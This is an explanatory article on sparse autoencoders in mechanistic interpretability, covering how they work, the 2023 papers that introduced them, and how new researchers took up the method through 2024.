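# The sparse autoencoder rush of 2023 to 2025 among new interpretability researchers

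## What a sparse autoencoder is and what the 2023 papers found

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of parts that researchers hope are meaningful. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internals of neural networks to work out how they arrive at their outputs. In the autumn of 2023 two teams reported that sparse autoencoders had extracted readable concepts from small language models, and for about two years afterwards many independent and junior researchers built, altered and tested their own. The researcher agarriga, in the Substack post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, places the height of the excitement in 2024 and says the mood turned when Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the method had disappointed them and that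 they were moving to other work.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers for each token, and each list is called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its own result back. Each layer contains a set of neurons called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP's activation has one number per neuron, which is how strongly that neuron fired on the token.

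Interpreting a model neuron by neuron works badly, although it is the natural thing to try. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an observer learns very little from knowing that it is on.

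One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a concept that the model keeps track of, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of numbers spread across many neurons. When a feature is present, the model adds some amount of its direction to the activation. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a post from June 2023, gives the example of a model that outputs "prince" because its activation was 2 × royal + 0.5 × male + 3 × young.

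A list of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A model that stores more features than that must let their directions overlap, so a reading of one feature picks up some of the others, an effect called interference. The overlap is still worthwhile if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any given token, because overlapping features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. According to Bricken and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier paper *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks learn this arrangement, called superposition, during training when the useful features are sparse. For full-sized language models, superposition remained a hypothesis, and researchers challenged it directly in 2026.

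Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with an example. A model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. The model's loss is its penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right every time and must guess among three options otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The Anthropic team had also trained models in which only one neuron fired at a time, and found those neurons polysemantic too. That persuaded them to stop trying to build interpretable models and instead decompose ordinary ones after training.

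### The autoencoder and its loss

The task is to recover the royal, male and young directions from many activations, without labels and without knowing how many directions there are. Sparsity makes this possible even though there are more unknown amounts to solve for than numbers in the activation. If nearly all the amounts are zero, the few that remain leave a recognisable pattern. Vision researchers worked on the same mathematical problem in the 1990s, calling it sparse dictionary learning.

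An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The simplest sparse version is the one that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x is the activation, a list of d numbers, and M is a grid of learned numbers with n rows and d columns. Each row is a direction fᵢ of length 1, and the n rows together are the dictionary. Usually n is larger than d. The encoder multiplies x by M, which measures how far x points along each direction, and adds b, a list of n learned offsets called the bias. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero, giving c, a list of n values. Each position in c is a learned unit called a latent, which is active when its value is above zero.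 The decoder uses Mᵀ, the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, to add up the directions in the amounts given by c. This produces x̂, the reconstruction.

The loss has two parts. The squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the sum of the squared differences between each number in the activation and its reconstruction. The L1 penalty, ‖c‖₁, is the sum of all the latents' values. The researcher chooses the weight α, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The directions must have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making c sparser, by making the values in c tiny and the directions long.

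A case small enough for pencil and paper shows the method succeeding and failing. Let activations have only two numbers, and let the dictionary hold three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and there is no bias. Multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the products measures how far one list points along the other. The result is 1 for any direction measured against itself and −½ for any two different directions.

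Suppose only feature 1 is present, at size 1, so that x = f₁. The encoder's three readings are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves c = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 1 × f₁, which equals x. Two numbers can therefore represent three features exactly, as long as only one feature is present at a time.

If features 1 and 2 are both present at size 1, then x = f₁ + f₂ = (½, √3/2). The reading along f₁ is 1 − ½ = ½, because feature 2 cancels half of it, an effect called interference. The reading along f₂ is also ½, and the reading along f₃ is −½ − ½ = −1, which ReLU sets to zero. So c = (½, ½, 0), and the decoder returns both features at half their proper size. The squared error is ¼ and the L1 penalty is 1, for a loss of ¼ + α, compared with α when feature 1 was alone. If all three features are present at size 1, the directions sum to (0, 0), so no method could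 recover the features.

In a more crowded dictionary, some directions point partly the same way, and the opposite error occurs. Two directions 60 degrees apart overlap by +½, so a feature at size 1 also activates its neighbour's latent at ½. A negative bias suppresses these false activations but also lowers the true ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that the biases are negative in practice. Anthropic's version of the autoencoder gives the encoder and decoder separate weights. After training, the encoder directions of similar latents tilt away from one another, which also reduces the false activations.

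Researchers choose α by trial and error. If it is too small, many latents help reconstruct each activation and individual ones mean little, but if it is too large, latents stop activating and the reconstruction gets worse. The L1 penalty also makes the values of active latents too small, a problem that prompted much of the later work on training methods.

### How researchers measure an autoencoder

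Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of active latents per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser representation. In the worked example, the token with one feature has an L0 of 1 and the token with two has an L0 of 2. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

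Squared error treats every part of the activation alike, while the model may depend heavily on some parts and hardly at all on others. So researchers also run a substitution test. They stop the model at the chosen layer, swap the activation for the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the model finish, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. They often express the result as the share of loss recovered:

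loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 100% means the reconstruction did not raise the loss, and 0% means it raised the loss as much as deleting the layer's output. High scores are easier to reach than they seem. Bricken and colleagues caution that deletion may be an especially bad point of comparison, and that a transformer with a small MLP, trained from scratch, can reach similar scores.

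Neither number measures whether a person can understand the latents. Many researchers measure that with an automated interpretability score, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons. In their version of the procedure, Cunningham and colleagues recorded where each latent was active in 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments that activated a latent most strongly, and GPT-4 wrote a description of what activates it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten new fragments, five that strongly activated the latent and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

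The ten test fragments total only 640 tokens per latent. Mixing strong examples with random text also makes the task easier, because a vague description can be enough to tell them apart. When Cunningham and colleagues scored on random fragments alone, the scores fell considerably, but the sparse autoencoder still beat the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers.

### From toy data to language models

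Both 2023 papers started from an informal post, Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published it on 13 December 2022, when all three worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company.

They began with artificial data built from directions they already knew. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about five of them in random amounts. Some directions came up more often than others, and some tended to appear together. Then they trained an autoencoder with 512 latents on these data points and looked for the original directions in its dictionary. They measured the match with mean max cosine similarity, which takes the similarity between each true direction and the closest learned direction, on a scale where 1 means identical, and averages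 it over all the true directions.

The autoencoder recovered the original directions almost completely over a tenfold range of α and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The researchers had half expected it to reconstruct the sums well from the wrong directions, which would have made a low loss useless as a sign of success. When α was too low, it did reconstruct the sums well but recovered the directions poorly.

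Results on language models were less clear. The team trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and fitted autoencoders to its MLP activations, which are 1,024 numbers wide, using dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents. They looked for three indirect signs that had pointed to the right settings on the toy data: dead latents, which never fire; a flat stretch in the loss as α changes; and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They did not rate the latents for readability. The signs did not match the toy pattern. Dictionaries of different sizes agreed poorly, with similarity never above about 0.4, and even the largest had no dead latents. The team took this, with heavy qualifications, as very weak evidence that the model stored more than 100,000 features.

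In a later review of the post, Sharkey regretted printing that figure, because readers had made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. The team had also mistakenly divided the L1 penalty in the loss by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty for larger dictionaries when they needed a stronger one. Logan Smith caught the problem while working on the paper with Cunningham. Sharkey estimated that the post moved this line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. The post's code was proprietary, so *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* rebuilt the toy experiment in June 2023 and put the new code on GitHub.

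Later accounts have confused who did what. For example, agarriga writes that two teams invented sparse autoencoders in 2023 and places Cunningham's at Conjecture. The interim report predates both papers. The September paper's title page lists Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs (the same person as Logan Smith) under EleutherAI, a group known for open language models. Cunningham has a second affiliation with MATS, a mentored training programme for new AI safety researchers, and Ewart has one with the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Sharkey is listed under Apollo Research, and Robert Huben has no affiliation. The page does not mention Conjecture. The confusion probably arose because Sharkey, who supervised the project, had previously worked there. The published version lists the names in a different order, so Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) is the same paper. Everyone on *Towards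 Monosemanticity* was at Anthropic.

A member of the first team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups had followed the interim report, though he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues describe their work as parallel. They had been testing sparse autoencoders as one of several approaches, and they credit Sharkey's group with singling out this one. The two groups reached similar results separately, which made each paper more believable.

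### What the two 2023 papers found

Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose streams are 512 and 1,024 numbers wide. For the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many latents as the stream has numbers, or 1,024 for the smaller model. They then used the automated score to compare 150 latents with 150 directions from each of four other sources: the raw coordinates of the activation, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis. The last two are standard statistical methods for finding directions in data.

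In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than any of these, but the lead shrank deeper into the model. By layer 4, independent component analysis scored about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder offered hardly any improvement. The paper suggests that later latents may relate more to what the model is about to output than to what it has just read, which a description based only on input text would miss. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the autoencoders worked less well there, and the scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

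The raw output gives a fair idea of the quality. These are the first five latents in the dictionary for layer 1, in their arbitrary order, with the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote, slightly shortened:

| GPT-4's description of the latent | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
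| the number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic put far more effort into a much smaller model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from its MLP. Most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

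"Towards Monosemanticity" gave more weight to human judgement than to any automatic metric. Adam Jermyn, one of its authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He used a 14-point rubric that covered how confident and specific his interpretation was and how well it fitted both the text and the effect on the next token. He judged examples from the whole range of activity because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning to a rater who sees only its strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. The sample was small, 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons, and the only rater was an author, but noise is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

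Claude, Anthropic's language model, also explained and predicted the latents much better than the neurons. When Claude judged from a description alone whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely to come next, it was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, with 50% as chance.

Readable latents would be of little use if their directions didn't affect the model's output, so both teams intervened on the model itself. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires on apostrophes, and removing it lowered the model's prediction of a following "s" more than that of any other token. They then used an existing test in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. At one layer of Pythia-410M, they replaced the values of a few latents with those from a sentence containing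 a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that other sentence. Editing latents brought the predictions equally close with fewer and smaller changes than editing principal components. The comparison covered one behaviour and one alternative method, and Cunningham and colleagues said more work was needed to show whether the result holds for others.

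Anthropic's main example was a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. No single neuron matched it; the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team also trained a second model from a different random start. The activity of a typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron.

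The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many latents the researcher gives it. Anthropic's smallest dictionary has one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three. One prefers letters, another prefers digits, and the third, which at first puzzled the team, fires on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. Larger dictionaries divide the concept further, an effect the team calls feature splitting. Anthropic's short summary of the paper describes dictionary size as a knob that sets the resolution at which one views the model. A less comfortable reading is that dictionary size partly determines what the "features" are. The team acknowledged that there may be no correct number of features.

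Both teams reported how much their dictionaries left out. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this is a severe drop in ability for an already weak model. Their autoencoders did worse on the MLP, where in some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score. Anthropic's main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and its largest recovered 94.5%.

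An appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a test of whether the latents reflected the model or merely the text. The team shuffled the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Jermyn rated the real model's latents higher, but the median automated score was higher for the shuffled model. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on only one particular token, which made them easy to describe and predict. A high automated score can therefore come from the text alone, a problem that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later documented across model sizes and layers.

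### Why the method suited newcomers

Cunningham and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, and a run finished in under an hour on a single A40 graphics card. Anthropic's runs used at least 160 times as much data, but the smaller amount was enough to produce a paper. The Pythia models and the Pile, the text collection used in both studies, were free to download. The training data needed no labels, because an autoencoder learns directly from the model's activations.

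The September paper gave people without a doctorate or a laboratory post an example to follow. Cunningham credited MATS with a great deal of help, Riggs and Huben lived on grants, OpenAI gave credits for the scoring, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing.

Researchers who wanted to train their own autoencoders soon had help. Anthropic's paper came with a long appendix of training advice and a commentary by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company. Nanda had replicated the main result on another one-layer model, and he published two trained autoencoders, a rough training codebase and a tutorial. More than half of his latents fell into a cluster that almost never fired and that he could not interpret, which gave readers an open problem to work on. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page lists a set of coding exercises published by November 2023 and,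 by August 2024, a guide to training an autoencoder in under 30 minutes on 16 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The work was also appealing because researchers could measure progress quickly and look at the results. They could try to lower the loss or improve the curve of accuracy against sparsity, and test a new idea about the penalty or the encoder within a day. They could then browse the latents alongside the text that activated them and find, for example, the one for closing brackets. The open problems listed by Bricken and colleagues included better algorithms, better metrics and the attention layers, which move information between tokens and which nobody had yet decomposed convincingly. The list also included scaling up, which was work for companies. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron for an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion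 parameters.

Anthropic's team looked for a single, easily measured quantity that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on a combination of manual inspection, reconstruction loss, how often latents fired, and toy problems with known answers. A newcomer with one graphics card could improve the reconstruction loss and L0 in an afternoon, but had no comparable way to check whether the latents described the model more accurately.

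## How new researchers took up the method, and how many did

The first newcomers took up sparse autoencoders before either of the 2023 papers came out. On 2 June 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs posted *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which reproduced the toy experiment. They planned to repeat Conjecture's work on small transformers, use automated interpretability to check whether the directions were easier to read than neurons, and then try larger models. They invited anyone with similar interests to join them in the weeks before SERI MATS, as the MATS programme was then called. They also mentioned that Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had replicated the toy result. He had done so at least four months before the publication of *Towards Monosemanticity*, of which he was the first author.

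### From a replication to a paper in sixteen weeks

Two weeks later the pair moved from artificial data to a real but tiny language model. For *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* they trained a six-layer transformer with a residual stream only 32 numbers wide, which took about nine hours on four RTX 3090 gaming cards. The model predicted text poorly. Its loss of 5.13 is equivalent to picking from about 170 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 on similar web text for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

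Like Conjecture before them, Cunningham and Riggs looked for agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They found that some directions had a nearly identical partner in the next larger dictionary, while the others matched no better than chance. Robert Huben simulated random vectors and got about the same similarity as for this second group, around 0.3. Most directions had a partner when the dictionary had 512 latents. At 2,048 latents, more directions had one, but they were a minority.

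The strongest examples for many directions looked readable, but the pair had not yet compared them with neurons or with other statistical methods. Automated scoring cost about 20 cents a query, and each method needed hundreds of scored units, so the pair ended the post by asking for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI credits later paid for the scoring.

Riggs's next post, *Tentatively Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM*, from 5 July, shows what the work was like from day to day. He trained two dictionaries on one MLP layer of Pythia-70M and treated agreement between them as the sign of a real feature, reasoning that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. He then examined one latent in detail and found that it fired on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language.

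One researcher read the examples that activated a latent most strongly among 500,000 tokens, and deleted the preceding words one at a time to see which ones mattered. He subtracted the latent's direction from the activations and found that only predictions about LaTeX changed. But the weaker examples included "$100 billion tariff", which did not fit the LaTeX pattern. So he tried every token in the model's vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and the ones that lowered it most tended to concern money.

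The 600 in the title is based on agreement between dictionaries. Riggs checked the top 70 latents by eye, spending about two minutes on each. He also reported that a standard way of reading off which words a direction promotes gave nonsense for this latent and for the ten best-matched ones. After training on more data, he added that some latents found by only one dictionary seemed meaningful, which weakens agreement as a test. Cunningham posted the automated comparison twelve days later, and the paper followed on 21 September.

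### What each release let a beginner skip

Anyone who wanted to use the method in October 2023 still had to write and debug a training program. On 23 October, 19 days after Anthropic's paper, Neel Nanda removed much of that work with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on a public one-layer model. Training on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single A6000, a professional graphics card, and the result recovered 92% of the loss.

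Nanda reported that his first few autoencoders failed because he set the sparsity penalty too high and almost every latent died. He had also forgotten to reset the decoder directions to length 1 during training, and he warned that this bug might have affected his other results.

Saving the activations for 2 billion tokens would have taken more disk space than he had, so he kept a shuffled buffer of activations from 1.5 million short passages, drew training batches from it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. This workaround spread widely, and the next two public releases copied it from him.

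Other people also took an interest in the rarely firing latents that Nanda could not interpret, about 60% of the total. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, and a second autoencoder with a different random start arrived at the same direction. A reader suggested in the comments that these latents were on their way to dying. The reader reasoned that training pushes useless latents to fire as rarely as possible, so if one direction is best for this, they will all drift towards it. Nanda found this persuasive. Three Anthropic researchers then took up his observation in a research note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, where they described the rare latents as a barrier to training larger dictionaries.

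Callum McDougall addressed a different obstacle, the difficulty of learning the subject. In late November 2023 he published *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, seven sets of browser-based programming exercises. The first five teach superposition on small models. In the sixth, students train sparse autoencoders on those models and recover all the features the models have learned. In the seventh, they interpret an autoencoder trained on a transformer. Every set came with solutions and tests that check students' code. McDougall had written the exercises for ARENA, a training course in AI safety, and released them separately after talking to Nanda and people in MATS. By his October 2024 update, he had expanded the material considerably for ARENA's next round.

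A beginner could also skip training by downloading someone else's dictionary. On 5 December 2023 Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionaries for all six MLP layers of Pythia-70M in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They had wanted to use dictionaries in another project, found none available, and expected others to be in the same position. Marks called them "decent, but not amazing", which fits the measurements. In the set with 32,768 latents per layer, only 12% to 23% of latents ever fired. In the smaller set, three of the six layers had an L0 of about 175 or more.

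The research continued in the comments under Marks's post, where a newcomer could follow one small result from start to finish. A reader asked how much the constantly firing latents contributed. Marks predicted that removing them from layer 3 would leave about 72% of the loss recovered. He then deleted the 2,041 most frequent latents and measured 77.9%, down from 90.2%. He concluded that those latents helped rebuild the activations in ways that mattered less to the model.

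Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist, trained autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, a more capable and much better studied model. His *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* appeared on 2 February 2024, with one autoencoder of about 25,000 latents for each of the 12 layers. Replacing the real activations with any one autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. A week earlier, Bloom had needed 20 hours and about $10 of rented computing to train one autoencoder. The new ones took about three hours each, so at the same hourly rate the whole set would have cost less than $20.

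Bloom credited much of the speed-up to ghost gradients, an Anthropic technique that gives dead latents something to learn. By the next day a reader had found a serious error in his implementation. He reran the experiments and reported that the technique had not been working as intended, and that halving the dictionary size had itself reduced the number of dead latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also tried ghost gradients and reported in April 2024 that they did worse than the older method until the team modified them. Bloom's autoencoders were still usable, and he suggested starter projects such as finding latents that fire together, duplicates in neighbouring layers, and cases where the standard display of a latent misleads.

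The standard display for a latent is a dashboard, a page that shows the text on which the latent fires and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic designed it, and McDougall wrote an open version. Neuronpedia took over the engineering work of generating and storing dashboards for hundreds of thousands of latents. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, had started the website in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons. For a time it was a role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

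After Bloom's release, Lin uploaded more than 3,000 latents from each of the 12 layers without asking first, and told Bloom in a comment. The two then refocused the site on sparse autoencoders and announced the change on 25 March 2024, when it had more than 600,000 dashboards online. Visitors could type in a sentence and see which latents fired, without installing anything. In the announcement, Lin and Bloom raised the question "what if SAEs suck?" and answered that they hoped the site would help people find out soon. A year later, the site held more than 60 million latents from 11 models.

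### Releases from the large laboratories

This earlier work studied models far weaker than the ones people were using. In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Adly Templeton and colleagues, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held that latent's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic let the public use this altered version, called Golden Gate Claude, for about a day. It talked about the bridge constantly, as agarriga recalls.

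The demonstration made the idea of steering clear to people with no technical background, but newcomers could not download Claude or its autoencoders, which were private. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, so the problem Nanda had met on one graphics card persisted at this scale. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, also a private model, but it released code and autoencoders for open models too.

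On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope*, a free set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and said it hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. In the technical paper, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain the release by noting that a full set of sparse autoencoders was expensive and difficult to make, while earlier tools such as linear probes cost little. This limited what people outside companies could attempt.

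The main release covers 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and 42 of the 9-billion one. Each layer has autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, in at least two dictionary sizes, which makes just over 400 autoencoders. Most came in several versions with different L0, bringing the total to more than 2,000. Together they have more than 30 million latents, but Lieberum and colleagues warn that many probably overlap, so this figure is not a count of concepts.

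A student could not have repeated the work. The activations for one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes. The team stored about 20 pebibytes in total, because recomputing the activations for each run would have cost much more than the disks. By the published timings, training one dictionary of 131,000 latents took about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. The team estimated that the project took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

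| Release | Model | Latents per dictionary | Tokens per dictionary | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, October 2023 | a one-layer model | 16,384 | 2 billion | 12 hours on one card |
| Marks and Mueller, December 2023 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 or 32,768 | 0.8 billion | none given |
| Bloom, February 2024 | GPT-2 Small | about 25,000 | 0.3 billion | 3 hours each |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, parts of 27B) | 16,384 to about 1 million | 4 to 16 billion | over 20% of GPT-3's training |

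Other suites followed, including *Llama Scope* (October 2024), which provided 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. After these releases, a beginner could start with a question about a fairly capable model and look up the latents. But everyone who used Gemma Scope inherited the same design choices and flaws. Lieberum and colleagues, who built Gemma Scope, noted that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of autoencoder quality.

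### From first post to paper

Cunningham's path shows how quickly someone could move from the edge of the subject to its centre. He went from the toy replication to a paper in sixteen weeks. By April 2024 he was one of five people recommending work by outside groups in *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal bulletin from Anthropic's interpretability team. He is also listed as an author on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which appeared less than a year after the toy replication.

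McDougall is on the same list, six months after publishing his exercises. He had released his free dashboard program in between, and Bloom and Neuronpedia were already relying on his dashboards. In 2025 he was first author of Gemma Scope 2, Google's successor to the 2024 suite. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the new suite covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

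Bloom trained the GPT-2 Small autoencoders as a MATS scholar in the winter of 2023 to 2024 and went on to mentor others. By September he was working on *A is for Absorption*, a study of one way that latents fail, discussed in a later section. He is listed last of its six authors, the position usually given to the supervisor. The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

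Adam Karvonen's case, the fourth, is more typical of the summer of 2024. In June he posted a beginner's explainer, *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders*. In August Lieberum and colleagues cited research he had led on measuring an autoencoder's quality. A year later ICML, another of the main conferences, published a paper he had co-authored on a new training method.

These are the people whose names recur, so they say little about the average newcomer, who probably wrote one post and moved on.

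### Mentors and money

Cunningham and Bloom both came through MATS, where Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored Bloom. Nanda and Conmy were also on the Google DeepMind team that built Gemma Scope, and Conmy had published notes on training autoencoders in December 2023. Nanda also influenced researchers he did not formally train. In July 2023, Riggs thanked Nanda for pushing him to be more exact about the dollar-sign latent, and McDougall consulted Nanda before releasing the exercises. In July 2024, Nanda published an annotated reading list that newcomers could use to decide what to read first.

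Nanda is also last author of at least seven papers cited in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, of Nanda's team, is first author of two. The other five list Bart Bussmann, Jacob Dunefsky or Aleksandar Makelov first.

agarriga puts much of the method's popularity down to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. This is hindsight, and the same post says that its author did not follow the excitement while it was happening. The acknowledgements do support a narrower claim, that a handful of people wrote the starter code, chose many of the projects and advised the trainees. At the time, the same people had reason to favour the method. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's team described its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders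 to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In a talk titled *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda called them his team's focus. A trainee who asked what to work on was therefore likely to hear about sparse autoencoders.

The funding was modest and came from several sources. Manifund, which lets individuals direct donors' money to projects they choose, funded Bloom's work, and Lightspeed Grants and individual donors also paid for it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work on risks from advanced AI, gave Neuronpedia a year's funding. Grants were available to cover what a newcomer needed, which was a few months' living expenses and a small budget for rented graphics cards.

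### How large the wave was

Nobody kept a register of the people who worked on sparse autoencoders, so every estimate relies on records kept for another purpose. The most detailed record is the list of posts under the "Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)" tag on LessWrong, the forum where most of the releases above first appeared. An undated copy of the list has 117 posts, the newest from 14 November 2024. One is Conjecture's report of December 2022, and the others are distributed as follows.

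| Month | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 3 |
| February | 0 | 5 |
| March | 0 | 10 |
| April | 1 | 11 |
| May | 0 | 3 |
| June | 3 | 10 |
| July | 2 | 17 |
| August | 0 | 11 |
| September | 4 | 11 |
| October | 4 | 12 |
| November | 2 | 4 |
| December | 3 | – |
| Total | 19 | 97 |

Posting picked up in March 2024, the month after Bloom's release and two months before Golden Gate Claude, so that demonstration cannot have started the increase. Free dictionaries are a plausible cause, but a MATS cohort was also working that winter, and the dates are not enough to distinguish their effects. July 2024 was the busiest month, with 17 posts, seven of them published from the 18th to the 22nd.

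Someone probably saved the copy soon after its newest post went up, so the November figure covers only about half the month and December is blank. The list therefore can't show whether posting declined at the end of 2024.

The total is also rough. It includes *LLMs are likely not conscious*, Nanda's general reading list, and two versions of the same Google DeepMind update, posted on the same day. Several entries are links to papers by company teams, while researchers who published a paper but never mentioned it on the forum are missing. Readers' votes give some indication of the mood. The most popular post, with 287 points, was the link to Anthropic's 2023 paper. The second, with 218, was *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a sceptical essay from August 2024 by Lewis Smith, who helped build Gemma Scope.

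The number of people is harder to count, because the page names an author on only 58 of the 117 posts. The other 59 show only a date and seem to be the ones with several authors. The 58 posts have 45 different authors, 37 of whom appear only once. If the joint posts typically had two to four authors, with much overlap, perhaps a hundred people or somewhat more wrote at least one post. That is a guess, but the order of magnitude is probably right. It counts only people who finished something and posted it there.

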